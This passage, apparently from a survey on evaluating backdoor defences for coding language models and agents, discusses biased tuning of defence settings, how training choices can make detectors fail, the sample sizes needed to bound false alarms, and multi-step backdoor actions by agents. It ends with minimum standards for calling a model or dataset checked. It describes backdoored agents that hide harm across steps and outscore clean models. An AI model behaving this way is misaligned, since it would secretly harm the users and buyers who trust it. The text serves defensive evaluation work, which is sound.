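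Researchers often choose a defence's settings using information that a defender wouldn't have. Le and colleagues assumed a known poisoning rate when they chose the settings for Qwen2.5-Coder. Yuan and colleagues recommend taking the ten most suspicious tokens and using a statistical threshold of 3, after finding that these values worked best on attacks from their own study. Raising the threshold further made recall drop sharply. The best threshold might differ for another attack, so a fair test would fix both values and then try triggers that weren't used to choose them.

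How the researchers trained the poisoned models also matters. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and the poisoning rate to train the backdoor unusually hard or unusually lightly. One detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on a text dataset. The paper covers older text models, but an attacker who publishes a checkpoint today can change the same settings. Yan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and trained for one to three epochs, which makes their results more convincing than results from a single standard training setup.

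Finally, many studies include too few clean models to measure false alarms. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 11% for 27 clean models, and lowering it to 1% would require about 300 clean models. The same rule applies to the ASR, so if no attack succeeds on 300 triggered inputs after a repair, the ASR for that trigger is below about 1%, with the same confidence.

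The clean models should also include some with natural backdoors like those Chen and colleagues found. A test that uses only clean models with unusually few natural backdoors will underestimate the rate of false alarms.

### Current coding models and agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of these defences on the leading coding models of late 2026. Outsiders can't poison a commercial model's pretraining or inspect its weights, so only the developer or evaluators with special access could run such a test. Developers may have run tests privately, but customers can't rely on unpublished results.

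Reese and colleagues argue that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract ideas. This claim seems too strong for code, given CodeScan's results, although CodeScan's users have to specify which vulnerability to look for.

Agents are harder to test because the harm can be spread over many steps. An agent might download a script while installing a package and run it ten minutes later, and neither command has to look suspicious alone. *BackdoorAgent* includes a preliminary test of whether a model's token probabilities can separate clean runs from backdoored ones. The researchers concluded that defences for standalone language models don't carry over directly to agents.

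*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports similar failures for existing defences that examine inputs and outputs separately. Its backdoored agents also did better on ordinary tasks than models without the extra training, so a company that picked the agent with the best test scores could choose a poisoned one. Evaluators should examine the full record of each task, including every command, and count a harmful action even if the agent finishes the job correctly.

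### When to call something checked

No amount of testing can show that a model or dataset is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues make the same point about repaired models, which can keep weaknesses that nobody has found. It is still useful to call a model or dataset "checked" if the checks met a minimum standard.

For a dataset, the minimum should be:

- a hash of the exact version, and records of where the files came from
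- a filter that has passed the stress test described earlier on a copy of this dataset, including runs with only about 20 planted samples
- a separate search for insecure code if the dataset will train a generator.

For a model, it should be:

- a hash of the weights and the chat template, or the provider's version name and the date for a rented model
- a list of the vulnerabilities, languages and kinds of program that the scan covered
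- evidence that the scanner finds backdoors planted in this model or a close relative, and how often it flags clean versions
- a person's review of anything the scanner flagged
- for an agent, tests on whole tasks with every command recorded.

Few customers can afford to poison copies of a large model and scan them. A customer who has only run a scanner should report which scanner they used and what it found, instead of saying the model has been checked.

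A supplier's statement could be this short: "We scanned version 2.1 on 5 December 2026 for cross-site scripting and disabled certificate checks in Python web applications. The scanner found nine of ten backdoors we planted in copies and flagged none of ten clean versions." A buyer could infer that the false alarm rate might still be as high as 26% and that a team writing Java would need another scan.
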